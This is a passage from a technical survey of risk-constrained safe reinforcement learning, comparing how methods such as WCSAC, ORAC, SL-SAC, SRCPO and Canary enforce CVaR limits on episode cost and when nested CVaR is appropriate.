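*WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adds a distributional cost critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The constrained quantity changes twice between the paper's introduction and its algorithm.

The introduction is about episodes. It objects to limits on mean cost because individual episodes can exceed them with high probability. Definition 2 then calls a policy safe if

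CVaR_α( Z(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ d at every step t

This is a limit on re-applied CVaR. At t = 0 the limit covers every start state, so it gives the percentile guarantee for discounted cost and keeps static CVaR below (2 − α)d. At later steps it can be far too strict. In the late-choice process with a budget of 0.8, no policy satisfies Definition 2, because both options exceed 0.8 when the choice is made.

The algorithm enforces something else again. Its critic predicts the mean Q and variance V of the discounted cost-to-go and estimates CVaR with the same Gaussian formula as TRC, where k depends only on α:

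Γ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + k √V(s, a)

The loss for the policy (the actor) averages the following over states from the replay buffer, with actions from the current policy:

entropy term − predicted reward + κ Γ(s, a)

The loss for the multiplier κ is the average of κ(d − Γ(s, a)) over the same kind of sample, so κ rises while the average Γ is above the budget d and falls while it is below. Training therefore compares d with an average over stored states. It does not constrain the CVaR of whole episodes or enforce a limit at every step.

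In the WCSAC paper, Yang and colleagues use a two-step example to criticise limits on mean cost. At each step, the agent can move, for a reward and cost of 1, or stay, for a reward and cost of 0. The budget for the episode is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean cost of 1.8 but exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes.

Now suppose the agent always moves. Without discounting, the cost-to-go is always 2 at the first step and 1 at the second, so Γ averages 1.5 over the states of these episodes. That is below 1.95, so κ falls to zero and nothing discourages moving, even though every episode costs 2, which is over budget.

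The average can also be too high. Suppose the agent always gambles in the late-choice process. Every episode visits the start, where CVaR is 0.72, and 60% of episodes reach the choice, where it is 1. The average over visited states is therefore 0.825. With a budget of 0.8, κ rises even though the static CVaR is within the limit. Old data can also raise the average. Suppose half the buffer comes from hazardous states that the agent visited early in training, where Γ is 40, and the other half comes from states it visits now, where Γ is 2. The average is 21, which exceeds a budget of 15 even though the current policy easily meets that budget.

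Because Γ is discounted, an implementation must also rescale the budget before comparing it with Γ. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Yang and colleagues' budget of 15 becomes about 1.5 if costs come evenly. In tests, their policy trained at α = 0.1 kept the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes under 15, but the training losses do not guarantee this.

The journal version, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), removes the Gaussian assumption by using a critic that learns quantiles, and reports good risk control. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, however, the multiplier in the 2023 version still follows the critic's estimate. Estimating cost-to-go more accurately does not turn a per-state limit into a limit on episode cost.

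### ORAC: the same constraint with different exploration

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic) extends WCSAC. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) first state a static limit on the CVaR of the policy's discounted cost. They then optimise an objective that contains the CVaR of Z(s, a), which they describe as an approximation of the static CVaR. The CVaR of Z(s, a) estimates the static CVaR only at the start of an episode.

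ORAC changes how the agent collects data. It trains several cost critics and lowers each predicted quantile in proportion to the critics' disagreement, which gives an optimistic estimate of CVaR. It estimates reward optimistically in a similar way. During exploration, it shifts the policy's average action towards high optimistic reward and low optimistic CVaR, within a set distance of the original policy. ORAC updates the policy, critics and multiplier as WCSAC does, so better exploration may find a better policy but does not change the constraint.

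The exploration rule also ignores past costs. It weights CVaR by the learned multiplier minus the gap between the budget and the optimistic CVaR from the current state, and replaces negative weights with zero. Suppose the multiplier is 2, the budget is 10 and the optimistic CVaR is 4. The weight would be 2 − (10 − 4) = −4, so the rule sets it to zero and considers only reward. It does the same even if the agent has already incurred a cost of 9 and is likely to finish over budget.

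McCarthy and colleagues define ORAC's α as the tail fraction, but their formula for the critic's CVaR uses it as a confidence level. Anyone who reimplements ORAC with α = 0.05, as in their maze, and follows the formula literally will average the worst 95% of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary mean.

### SL-SAC: measured episodes drive the multiplier

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* introduces SL-SAC, a hybrid. Its actor still penalises the CVaR of Z(s, a) at replayed states. Its multiplier λ, however, follows the costs of recent episodes:

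λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( CVaR_α(recent episode costs) − d ) )

η is a step size. The method takes the CVaR of undiscounted total costs once over the whole set of episodes. This estimates static CVaR without relying on the critic, an average over states or discounting. If the policy and multiplier stabilize during training, the recent episodes meet the intended limit. This small change is well worth making to an existing WCSAC implementation.

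The limit then applies to the policy as it acts in training, with randomly varying actions. The paper's tests use deterministic actions and report mean episode cost, so they don't show whether the final policies meet the CVaR limit. The paper also bounds the probability of exceeding the budget, but the bound applies to Z(s, a), not the cost of an episode. The level is a tail fraction earlier in the paper but a confidence level in this theorem. For the worst 10% of an exponential tail, the confidence level is 0.9, which gives a bound of 3.7%. Using 0.1, as printed, gives 33%.

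In the hybrid, the multiplier sets how strongly the actor avoids per-state CVaR, but it doesn't correct the direction of the policy update, so a stronger penalty can raise static CVaR.

In the late-choice process, with a budget of 0.8 and equal reward for both options, any positive λ leads the policy to choose the sure cost. The measured CVaR is then 0.98, above the budget, so λ rises and strengthens the preference for the sure cost. Training therefore never reaches the gamble, which would meet the limit with a CVaR of 0.72.

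If the gamble earns 0.01 more reward, the result depends on where λ starts. The gamble's penalty is larger by 0.02λ, so the agent gambles while λ is below 0.5. The measured CVaR is then under budget and λ falls to zero. If λ starts above 0.5, the agent takes the sure cost and λ grows without limit. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that an update based on CVaR raises λ at least as much as one based on mean cost, but a larger increase doesn't help here.

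A multiplier that keeps rising while measured CVaR stays flat or gets worse is therefore a warning sign, but it can also mean that no policy meets the limit, or that the agent hasn't found one that does.

### Mazes that test exploration

Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of choosing actions by per-state CVaR. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods in a maze with a short and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes a further 32 points on average. The agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. The long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

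| Method | Mean return | CVaR of return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on mean return | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional critic, actions chosen by mean | 3 | −73 |
| Distributional critic, per-state CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional critic, per-state CVaR in training too | −32 | −32 |
| Policy gradient on whole-episode CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

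The third method is also inconsistent because its critic learns what happens if the agent keeps choosing by the mean, but the agent then chooses by CVaR. Using the CVaR rule in training as well removes this mismatch. Greenberg and colleagues call that version valid, but matching the critic to the policy doesn't make the policy optimal, as the late-choice process shows.

The whole-episode gradient targets static CVaR and did no better, so the per-state rule cannot be the main reason for the poor results. Greenberg and colleagues blame "blindness to success". The gradient uses only the worst 5% of episodes, and the agent took the long path in none of those. Soon, in all of them, the agent avoided the guard, never reached the target and lost exactly 32 points. Because the returns were identical, the gradient was zero. To counter this, CeSoR starts training with α = 1 and lowers it gradually.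 It also samples difficult conditions more often.

The maze is also a poor test of the per-state rule because it has one main risk, which the agent learns about only when it meets the guard. Until then, the choice between the paths looks much the same from a later state as from the start.

McCarthy and colleagues use a version of the same maze with separate costs. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. With a budget of 5 and α = 0.05, only the long path meets the CVaR limit. When the guard was present in 15% of episodes, WCSAC found the long path in 60% of training runs and ORAC found it in all of them. At 10%, WCSAC found it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. These results support ORAC's exploration method, but they don't show that either algorithm enforces a static limit.

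### Two corrections and their limits

Lim and Malik's correction carries a threshold through the episode. In terms of costs, the agent starts with the critic's VaR of the total cost as the threshold ν and updates it after each step as CVaR-CPO does. It then picks the action with the smallest expected excess of cost-to-go over the remaining threshold. In the late-choice process, the best policy has a VaR of 0 because 64% of its episodes cost nothing. At the choice, the expected excess is 0.6 for the gamble and 0.98 for the sure cost, so the agent correctly gambles.

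Lim and Malik prove that this rule follows the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the critic already has the policy's cost distributions. Under a further condition, training leaves those distributions unchanged. It is an open question whether training reaches them from other starting points.

In the late-choice process, the critic can keep the agent on the worse policy. Suppose the critic has learned the policy that takes the sure cost. The VaR of that policy is 0.98. With 0.98 as the threshold, the expected excess is 0.012 for the gamble and 0 for the sure cost, so the agent keeps taking the sure cost and the threshold stays at 0.98.

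Lim and Malik's experiments are nevertheless encouraging. Their corrected rule achieved a better CVaR than the per-state rule at every level they tested in a small synthetic task, and it also did better in a stock-option task. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs per method, the corrected rule had the best CVaR, while the per-state rule had a lower mean return and a worse CVaR than training on the mean.

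Zhou and colleagues propose Trajectory Q-Learning (TQL), in which the critic and the policy both receive the episode's history so far, and the critic predicts the return of the whole episode. They prove that the critic converges for a fixed policy, and that switching to the actions with the best predicted whole-episode risk never makes the policy worse. In their two-decision example, TQL corrects the failure by choosing the risky action both times. In a small grid task, it also found a better policy than Lim and Malik's method, which improved only slightly on the per-state rule. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small size of that improvement to the approximate threshold.

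Their guarantees do not include convergence from an arbitrary critic, which remains unproved. The theory also assumes that each action leads to a known next state and that only the rewards are random, and the experiments use simple tasks. Because next states are known and the history contains past states and actions but not rewards, a deterministic TQL policy follows a fixed sequence of actions from a given start state. It cannot adapt to the rewards it has received, although the best policy for a static objective may need to. When start states vary, the stated objective averages the risk values of the start states, which for CVaR is weaker than a static objective.

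Both corrections also optimise the risk of a single return. Neither proof covers a separate cost limit with a multiplier that changes during training.

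## Make the update match the episode-level limit

Lim and Malik's rule takes its threshold from the critic, so a critic that has learned a poor policy can keep the agent on that policy. It is more reliable to set the threshold ν before training and give the agent the cost accumulated so far in the episode as an extra input. The limit on static CVaR then becomes a limit on an ordinary average, which PPO and trust-region methods can handle.

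### From a CVaR limit to an expected-cost limit

By the threshold formula, static CVaR is at most d exactly when some ν satisfies ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α ≤ d. Subtracting ν and multiplying by α gives

E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(d − ν)

For a fixed ν, the right side is a constant, and the left side is the average of a single cost, (C − ν)⁺, which the agent incurs when the episode ends. With d = 25, α = 0.1 and ν = 20, this final cost is 7 for an episode with C = 27 and 0 for an episode with C = 18. Its average must be at most 0.5.

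This term depends on the past only through y, the cost accumulated so far. If the policy and critic receive the augmented state (s, y), an ordinary critic can predict the term's average value from its current input. As Muni and colleagues recount, Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that dynamic programming on this kind of augmented state can optimise static CVaR.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) proves that the identity behind Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) also holds here. The difference in expected penalty between two policies is a weighted average of how much the new policy's actions add to the old policy's expected penalty, taken over the augmented states that the new policy visits. Updates on single states therefore add up to the right change for whole episodes, as they do for mean cost.

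In the two-stage example, with α = 0.1 and a budget of 1.5, setting ν = 0 turns the CVaR limit into a limit of 0.15 on mean cost. Left meets this limit with a mean cost of 0.13, and right exceeds it with 0.20. Dividing these means by α gives the static CVaRs, 1.3 and 2.0. At B, the critic predicts 1.3 after left and 2.0 after right, so the update favours left. Per-state CVaR gave 4 and 2 there, and favoured right.

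This update also handles the late-choice process correctly, where a rising multiplier previously pushed the agent towards the worse option. With α = 0.5, a budget of 0.8 and ν = 0, the average cost above ν must be at most 0.4. The gamble meets this limit with an average of 0.36, while the sure cost exceeds it with 0.588. At the choice itself, the critic predicts 0.6 for the gamble and 0.98 for the sure cost, so a larger multiplier now pushes the agent towards the gamble.

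### Choosing the threshold

A badly chosen ν can make the limit too strict but never too loose, because ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α is at least as large as the static CVaR for every ν. In the two-stage example, left passes for any ν between about −0.02 and 1.22. It fails outside that range, although its static CVaR is within budget. Right fails at every ν because the expression is never below 2.0.

Only values of ν from 0 to d are worth trying. At ν = 0 the limit is E[C] ≤ αd, which is a mean limit of 2.5 when d = 25 and α = 0.1. At ν = d no episode's cost may exceed d. Below 0 the mean limit becomes tighter, and above d no policy can meet the limit.

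Setting ν too high is better than setting it too low. When ν rises by 1, the expression changes by the average of 1 − P(C > ν)/α over that interval, which lies between −9 and 1 at α = 0.1. A threshold 1 above the VaR therefore overstates CVaR by at most 1, while a threshold 1 below it can overstate CVaR by up to 9. This makes a coarse grid workable: with eleven thresholds from 0 to 25 in steps of 2.5, every policy with a static CVaR of 22.5 or less passes at one or more of them.

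An algorithm can also learn ν during training by raising it when more than a fraction α of recent episodes have costs above ν and lowering it when fewer do. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues similarly adjust ν together with the policy and the multiplier. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier methods for CVaR constraints, including this one, guarantee only local convergence.

Training can get stuck on one policy even when another that meets the limit earns more reward. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, suppose one policy costs 100 in 2% of episodes and nothing otherwise, while another always costs 24 but earns more reward. Their static CVaRs are 20 and 24, so both meet the limit. But when the constraint is evaluated at the current ν, the first policy passes only if ν is at most 6.25, and the second only if ν is at least 23.9. An algorithm that finds the first policy will lower ν to 0, where the second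 appears to be far over the limit. Neither passes at ν = 15, so small adjustments to ν do not take training from one policy to the other. A search over the whole range of ν would find both.

### What the policy gains from the extra input

Giving the policy the cost so far can also let it earn more reward under the same limit. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with an accumulated cost of 5 in half of its episodes and 20 in the other half. From there, a shortcut earns extra reward but adds 10 to the cost, and the normal route adds nothing. The limit is 25 and α = 0.1.

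A policy that receives only the robot's position must treat both cases alike. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, a fraction p/2 of episodes cost 30. At most 5% of episodes can cost 30, because the other half of the worst tenth then cost 20 and the average over the worst tenth reaches the limit of 25. So the robot can take the shortcut in at most 10% of its episodes.

A policy that also receives the cost so far can always take the shortcut when that cost is 5, since those episodes end with a total cost of 15. When the cost so far is 20, it can take the shortcut one time in ten. The static CVaR is again 25, but the robot now takes the shortcut in 55% of its episodes.

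The best policy here has to randomise after incurring a cost of 20, because always taking the shortcut there would break the limit and never taking it would give up some reward. Hau and colleagues point out that an agent that only optimises CVaR does not need to randomise, because mixing actions cannot improve on the best deterministic policy. When the reward is separate from the cost limit, mixing actions can improve on it. PPO policies already randomise, but many evaluations replace the random action with the most likely or average action, which can raise or lower the static CVaR.

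### The procedure in order

1. Add y to the inputs of the policy and of every critic. The reward critic needs it too, because the agent's later actions now depend on y. If episodes stop at a fixed step, add the step number as well.
2. Choose a threshold ν between 0 and d.
3. At the end of each episode, charge a cost of (C − ν)⁺, and set the limit on its average to α(d − ν). Use no discounting for this cost.
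4. Train with PPO and a multiplier, or with a trust-region method. Update the multiplier from the average payment in recent episodes, not from the critic.
5. Repeat for other values of ν. Among the policies that meet their own limit, keep the one with the highest reward.

A distributional critic can reduce the computation in step 5. It predicts the distribution of cost-to-go, so the expected excess over any ν is the average of (y + predicted quantile − ν)⁺ over the quantiles. The critic then does not have to be retrained whenever ν changes, but it still has to be updated as the policy changes.

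### Late payments, larger states and discounting

The main practical difficulty is that the payment arrives only once, at the end. In a 1,000-step episode, the critic must learn from that one number which of the earlier steps mattered. Muni and colleagues spread the payment over the episode. They work with rewards, and in terms of costs their per-step charge without discounting is

(y + c − ν)⁺ − (y − ν)⁺

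Here c is the cost of the current step, and the charge is the part of c that takes the episode's total cost above ν. With ν = 20, a step cost of 3 after a total of 18 gives a charge of 1, and all later cost is charged in full. For ν ≥ 0, the charges add up to (C − ν)⁺, so the limit stays the same and training gets earlier feedback. However, the charge is zero until the total cost passes ν, so if the best ν is high and few episodes reach it, most episodes still give the agent no information about cost.

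This redistribution also solves a mathematical problem in discounted tasks without an end. Bäuerle and Ott's version gives no reward at intermediate steps, and in these tasks the final payment never arrives, so a critic that predicts zero everywhere is consistent with its own targets. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only such solution among bounded functions, and that the correct value function is unbounded. With their per-step charge, repeated updates converge to the correct value from any bounded starting point. They also prove bounds on the error from dividing the threshold into a grid, which shrink as the grid becomes finer, and use these bounds to build value-iteration and Q-learning algorithms. The algorithms maximise the CVaR of discounted return and have no separate cost limit, but the per-step charge can serve as the cost in a constrained method.

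The extra input enlarges the state space, so the critic must learn to evaluate the same position at many different levels of accumulated cost, including levels that rarely occur.

If C is a discounted sum, the remaining threshold grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, it can grow about 23,000-fold over 1,000 steps, which makes it a poor input for a neural network. Muni and colleagues prove that an algorithm can clip this input without loss. If each step costs at most 1, later discounted costs cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. The threshold's exact value therefore doesn't matter when it is above 100, because the episode can no longer exceed ν, or when it is below zero, because the episode has already exceeded ν.

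There are two ways to keep track of discounting. Kim and colleagues start the spent cost at zero and add a third input, γᵗ, so the critic can convert between the two scales. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a single input, called stock. For costs, stock that starts at −ν is the negative of the remaining threshold that CVaR-CPO tracks.

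For a limit on undiscounted episode cost, the simplest choice is a cost discount factor of 1, which is possible when episodes are finite. This setting needs checking, because a program that reuses the reward discount factor would give almost no weight to a cost at the end of a long episode.

### Published versions and their guarantees

Kim and colleagues apply the reduction to spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of cost with weights that never decrease as cost rises. CVaR is the case with equal weights inside the tail and zero weight outside it. Their algorithm, SRCPO, has an inner problem of finding the best policy for a given threshold and an outer problem of finding the best threshold.

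One policy network takes the threshold ν as an input, so it can handle many thresholds. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws ν from a distribution that it trains to favour thresholds that give high reward without violating the limit. This avoids the local search that trapped the algorithm in the earlier two-policy example. Kim and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one for the inner problem if there are finitely many augmented states and actions and some policy stays strictly below the limit. If the set of thresholds is also finite, the distribution converges to the best ones, though the proofs don't cover neural networks.

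Kim and colleagues tested SRCPO and other methods on simulated navigation and walking tasks with a limit on the worst 25% of outcomes. SRCPO earned the most reward among the methods whose average cost was under the threshold. A WCSAC variant earned more in the navigation tasks but exceeded the threshold, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its averaging of per-state risks. SRCPO took almost ten hours to train on one navigation task, about twice as long as CVaR-CPO.

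These results are weak evidence for the augmented state. For a fair comparison with other methods, Kim and colleagues removed the spent cost from the inputs of the policy and critic networks in both SRCPO and CVaR-CPO. Also, the training curves show average cost, not static CVaR.

The update can still be correct if the networks do not receive the spent cost y as an input. In SRCPO's formula, the algorithm adds y to the critic's predicted quantiles outside the network. If the policy receives only s, the distribution of cost-to-go depends only on s, so a critic without y can predict it. The algorithm can then add the known y and compute the correct expected payment. This is a useful partial fix for existing code because it corrects the policy update without changing the networks. However, it cannot find policies that depend on y, such as the one that takes the shortcut only when the spent cost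 is low.

Ávila Pires and colleagues take a more general approach, predicting the whole distribution of return for each combination of state and stock. They determine which objectives dynamic programming can then optimise, including CVaR and keeping a total near a target. For these objectives, they prove performance bounds and show that a policy needs only the current state and stock, not the full history. Their deep-learning agent, DηN, combines this idea with a standard distributional method. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various requested scores when given different starting stocks. This flexibility would help with the search over ν, since training a policy on many starting stocks also trains it for many thresholds.

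### Limiting the percentile through the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess use the spent cost without a threshold ν. Their algorithm, Canary, aims directly at the percentile guarantee P(C > d) ≤ α. It requires the mean μ to be at most d, and

(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)²

Under these conditions, the worst-case bound on CVaR from Cantelli's inequality, μ + σ√(1/α − 1), is at most d, so the percentile guarantee holds.

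The variance requires the average of C², which is not a sum of ordinary step costs. Without discounting, however,

C² = Σₜ ( cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ )

TRC omits the second term, which is the product of past and current costs. Once the state includes y, an ordinary critic can estimate this sum, and Canary can use a CPO-style update.

Canary has the advantage of learning from more episodes. With α = 0.02 and 100 episodes, about two episodes determine an estimate of the CVaR tail, but every episode with any cost contributes to the mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain regularity conditions, the relative noise in CVaR estimates grows in proportion to 1/α. The noise in Canary's estimates depends instead on the fraction of episodes with any cost.

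The tests used α = 0.02, undiscounted costs and 30 training runs per task. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. The results come from the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs within the 2% limit | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
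| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary met the percentile limit most reliably, or tied for most reliable, but CVaR-CPO earned more reward in every task. CVaR-CPO also tracks the cost accumulated so far in an episode, yet it broke the limit in every EcoAnt run. Stating the limit correctly is therefore not enough if training has to estimate it from very few tail episodes.

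In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run violated the method's own, stricter limit, the Cantelli condition, on average during the second half of training. Most of these runs still met the percentile limit because the Cantelli condition is so conservative. Canary's theoretical bound on violations after an update gives no guarantee in these tests, because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and becomes infinite at the cost discount of 1 that they used.

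In the same data, a Gaussian assumption badly underestimates the chance of exceeding the budget. With the means and standard deviations that Canary reached, that chance would be about one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The measured rates were about two million times higher for EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher for PointGoal.

Training the same algorithm with and without the spent cost in the state would test the repair most directly. Kim and colleagues' main comparison leaves the spent cost out of the networks throughout, and Tangri and Calliess compare whole algorithms that differ in several other ways. The argument for the augmented state is therefore mainly mathematical, and its practical benefit in deep reinforcement learning remains largely unmeasured.

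### Tracking the tail level instead can fail

In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed a different extra input, the current tail level. It starts at α and changes at each step according to the exact decomposition of static CVaR. This looked attractive because the level always lies between 0 and 1, while spent cost can grow without limit. One calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level.

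The counterexample by Hau and colleagues has one decision. They state it in rewards, so each cost here is 100 minus the reward. An episode starts with a fair coin toss. After tails, the episode costs 90. After heads, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The tail level is α = 0.5.

If the agent takes the sure cost, the worst half of episodes are those with heads, and the static CVaR is 100. If it gambles, 20% of episodes cost 150, 50% cost 90 and 30% cost nothing. The worst half consists of the 20% at 150 and 30% at 90, which average 114. Taking the sure cost is better, and mixing the two actions does not help.

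The decomposition replaces the probability of heads with w and takes the worst case over w. With these numbers, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tail level after heads equals w. The table shows the resulting value for each action.

| w, also the level after heads | Sure cost | Gamble | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

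For a fixed action, the highest value over all w is the correct static CVaR, which is 100 for the sure cost and 114 for the gamble. But the method of Chow, Tamar and colleagues first picks the action with the lower value at each w, then takes the highest of those values. In the last column that is 96, at w = 0.6, so the method reports a CVaR that no policy achieves. With a limit of 97, it would report that the limit holds, although even the best policy exceeds it.

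The method can also return the wrong policy. The two actions tie at a level of 0.6, so it may choose the gamble, whose true CVaR is 114. A finer grid of levels does not help, because the calculation is already exact at 0.6. The error comes from letting the action depend on w, when a real agent sees only that the coin came up heads.

Godbout and Durand describe the failure as an inconsistent assignment of levels. Suppose the policy gambles after heads when the level is 0.6 or more and takes the sure cost otherwise. Starting from 0.5, the method assigns a level of 0.6 after heads, so the agent gambles. But when it gambles, the worst half of episodes corresponds to a level of 0.4 after heads, where the policy would take the sure cost. If the policy instead takes the sure cost at exactly 0.6, the worst half corresponds to a level of 1, where it would gamble. So no level after heads matches both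 the agent's action and its true worst episodes.

Godbout and Durand prove that the reported value is correct exactly when a consistent assignment exists for some worst-case weighting of the episodes. Otherwise, the method always overstates the policy's safety.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target level, because a single policy for all starting levels can fail. They show this with another of Hau and colleagues' tasks, in which one state has three actions. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that state, but each requires a different action there.

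The threshold method avoids this failure because ν and the policy are both chosen to minimise the same expression, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. In the coin example, ν = 90 gives 100 for the sure cost and 114 for the gamble, and no other ν gives a lower value for either. In the level method, the policy is chosen to lower the value and the weights to raise it, so the order matters. Hau and colleagues prove that tracking the level works for optimising VaR, where the best levels and the best policy also move the value in the same direction.

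Several later algorithms built on the 2015 method, and Hau and colleagues list an application to motion planning for automated vehicles among those affected. You can tell which method an implementation uses by how its extra input changes. A threshold or spent cost has the units of cost and changes at each step by that step's cost. A tail level stays between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies it by a weight that depends on the next state.

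## Decide when a nested limit is the right one

An agent meets a static limit by following a plan made at the start. In some tasks, though, someone reassesses the risk during the episode based only on what can still happen. Nested CVaR suits those tasks better, although its value is hard to interpret and a nested limit can still fail when rechecked later.

### The cost of replanning

In *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, Osogami and Morimura (2015) describe a traveller going from A to C. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise. After 10 minutes, the traveller reaches either B or B′ and learns whether traffic is normal or busy. From B, the rest of the trip takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. From B′, the direct road takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise.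 The traveller can also cross from B′ to B in 5 minutes.

With travel time as the cost and α = 0.2, an optimal static plan is to go to B′, then cross to B if traffic is normal and take the direct road if it is busy. But a traveller who recomputes CVaR at B′ in busy traffic gets 150 for the direct road and 115 for crossing to B, so they cross.

| Traveller | Normal traffic | Busy traffic | Mean | Static CVaR |
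|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the static plan | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 96 |
| Recomputes CVaR at B′ | 65 | 125 | 77 | 125 |
| Minimises nested CVaR | 60 | 120 | 72 | 120 |

The traveller who recomputes always goes from A to B′ to B to C, which takes 5 minutes longer than going through B directly. The nested calculation works back from the later choice, so it selects B from the start. Nested CVaR therefore gives a shorter trip than replanning every time. The static plan has a better mean and a better tail than nested CVaR, but only if the traveller keeps to that plan.

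### One value per state

Nested CVaR also needs no record of the cost already spent. Adding a known amount to every outcome raises CVaR by exactly that amount, so past cost changes the value of every action equally and cannot affect which is best. The lowest nested value of a state therefore satisfies a Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow:

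N(s) = min over actions of CVaR_α( c + N(s′) )

When nested CVaR is the whole objective, the policy and critic need only the ordinary state, plus the time left if episodes stop at a fixed step. Static CVaR needs the augmented state, which makes the critic's task harder. Nested CVaR mostly loses this advantage when the agent maximises a separate reward under a nested limit, as explained below.

### Protection against errors in the simulator

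Nested CVaR applies weights of up to 1/α at every step, and one can think of an adversary choosing them to raise the expected cost.

The nested CVaR is therefore the highest expected cost an adversary can cause. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a unit cost at each of 1,000 steps, an adversary at α = 0.1 can raise each chance to 20%, which gives an expected cost of 200, equal to the nested CVaR.

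Such protection is useful when the simulator's probabilities may be wrong. The right α then depends on how wrong they could be. If the simulator might understate a probability by a factor of two, α should be 0.5. The protection doesn't cover events that the simulator never produces, because the adversary cannot add them. It can also be excessive, because the adversary can choose a different error at every step, while real errors are often consistent. For example, a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one is usually more slippery everywhere.

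Nested CVaR also does not count avoidable costs outside the tail. Osogami and Morimura show that this can be fixed by using a weighted sum at each step, with weight η on the mean and 1 − η on CVaR. In the earlier variant of the two-stage example, where the free ending offers a choice between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1, a mixture with η = 0.1 gives 1.82 for choosing 0 and 1.91 for choosing 1, so the agent avoids the needless cost. Osogami and Morimura note that minimising this mixture also amounts to protecting against uncertain probabilities.

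### Why the number is hard to use

The main objection to nested CVaR is that its value doesn't measure how costly the worst episodes are. In the 1,000-step example, the average cost of the worst episodes, which is the static CVaR, is only about 28. A nested limit also gives almost no percentile guarantee over a long episode.

Nested CVaR also depends on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose an episode's total cost is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and is the sum of independent, identically distributed step costs. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is 17.55 above the mean, however many steps there are. With 100 steps, each step cost has a standard deviation of 1 and adds 1.755, so nested CVaR is 175.5 above the mean. With 400 steps, it is 351 above the mean, twice as far. A budget chosen for one step length is therefore wrong for another.

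### From nested simulation to single transitions

In 2015 Tamar, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor published a policy gradient for coherent risk measures that covers both static and nested forms. For nested CVaR, it uses the adversary's weights:

1. In each state, find the VaR of c + N(s′). The worst weights are 1/α for outcomes above it and 0 for outcomes below it.
2. Hold those weights fixed and compute the gradient of the weighted average cost. This works because the weights already maximise that average, so a small change in them has no first-order effect.
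3. Add the effect of the policy change on the values of later states, using the same weights.

The difficulty with a nested limit is estimating the VaR and CVaR in each state. Coache and colleagues explain that earlier actor-critic algorithms used nested simulation, which generates many extra transitions from every state an episode visits. Generating 100 extra transitions per state for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes 100 million transitions. Nested simulation is also impossible with most real systems, because nobody can return a robot or a market to the same state 100 times.

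Coache and colleagues avoid this by using elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if some loss function, called a scoring function, has its lowest average at the true value. Squared error is such a function for the mean, which is why an ordinary critic can learn from one observed transition at a time. CVaR is not elicitable on its own, but it is jointly elicitable with VaR.

Let x = c + N(s′) be the observed target, ν the estimated VaR and N the estimated CVaR. With α as the tail fraction, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the estimates, one of their scoring functions is

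score = log(N + K) + ( ν + (x − ν)⁺/α + K ) / (N + K)

K is a constant large enough to keep N + K positive. The numerator contains the threshold formula, so for any fixed N, the average score is lowest when ν is the VaR. At that ν, the average of the numerator is the true CVaR plus K, and the derivative of the average score with respect to N is zero when N equals the true CVaR.

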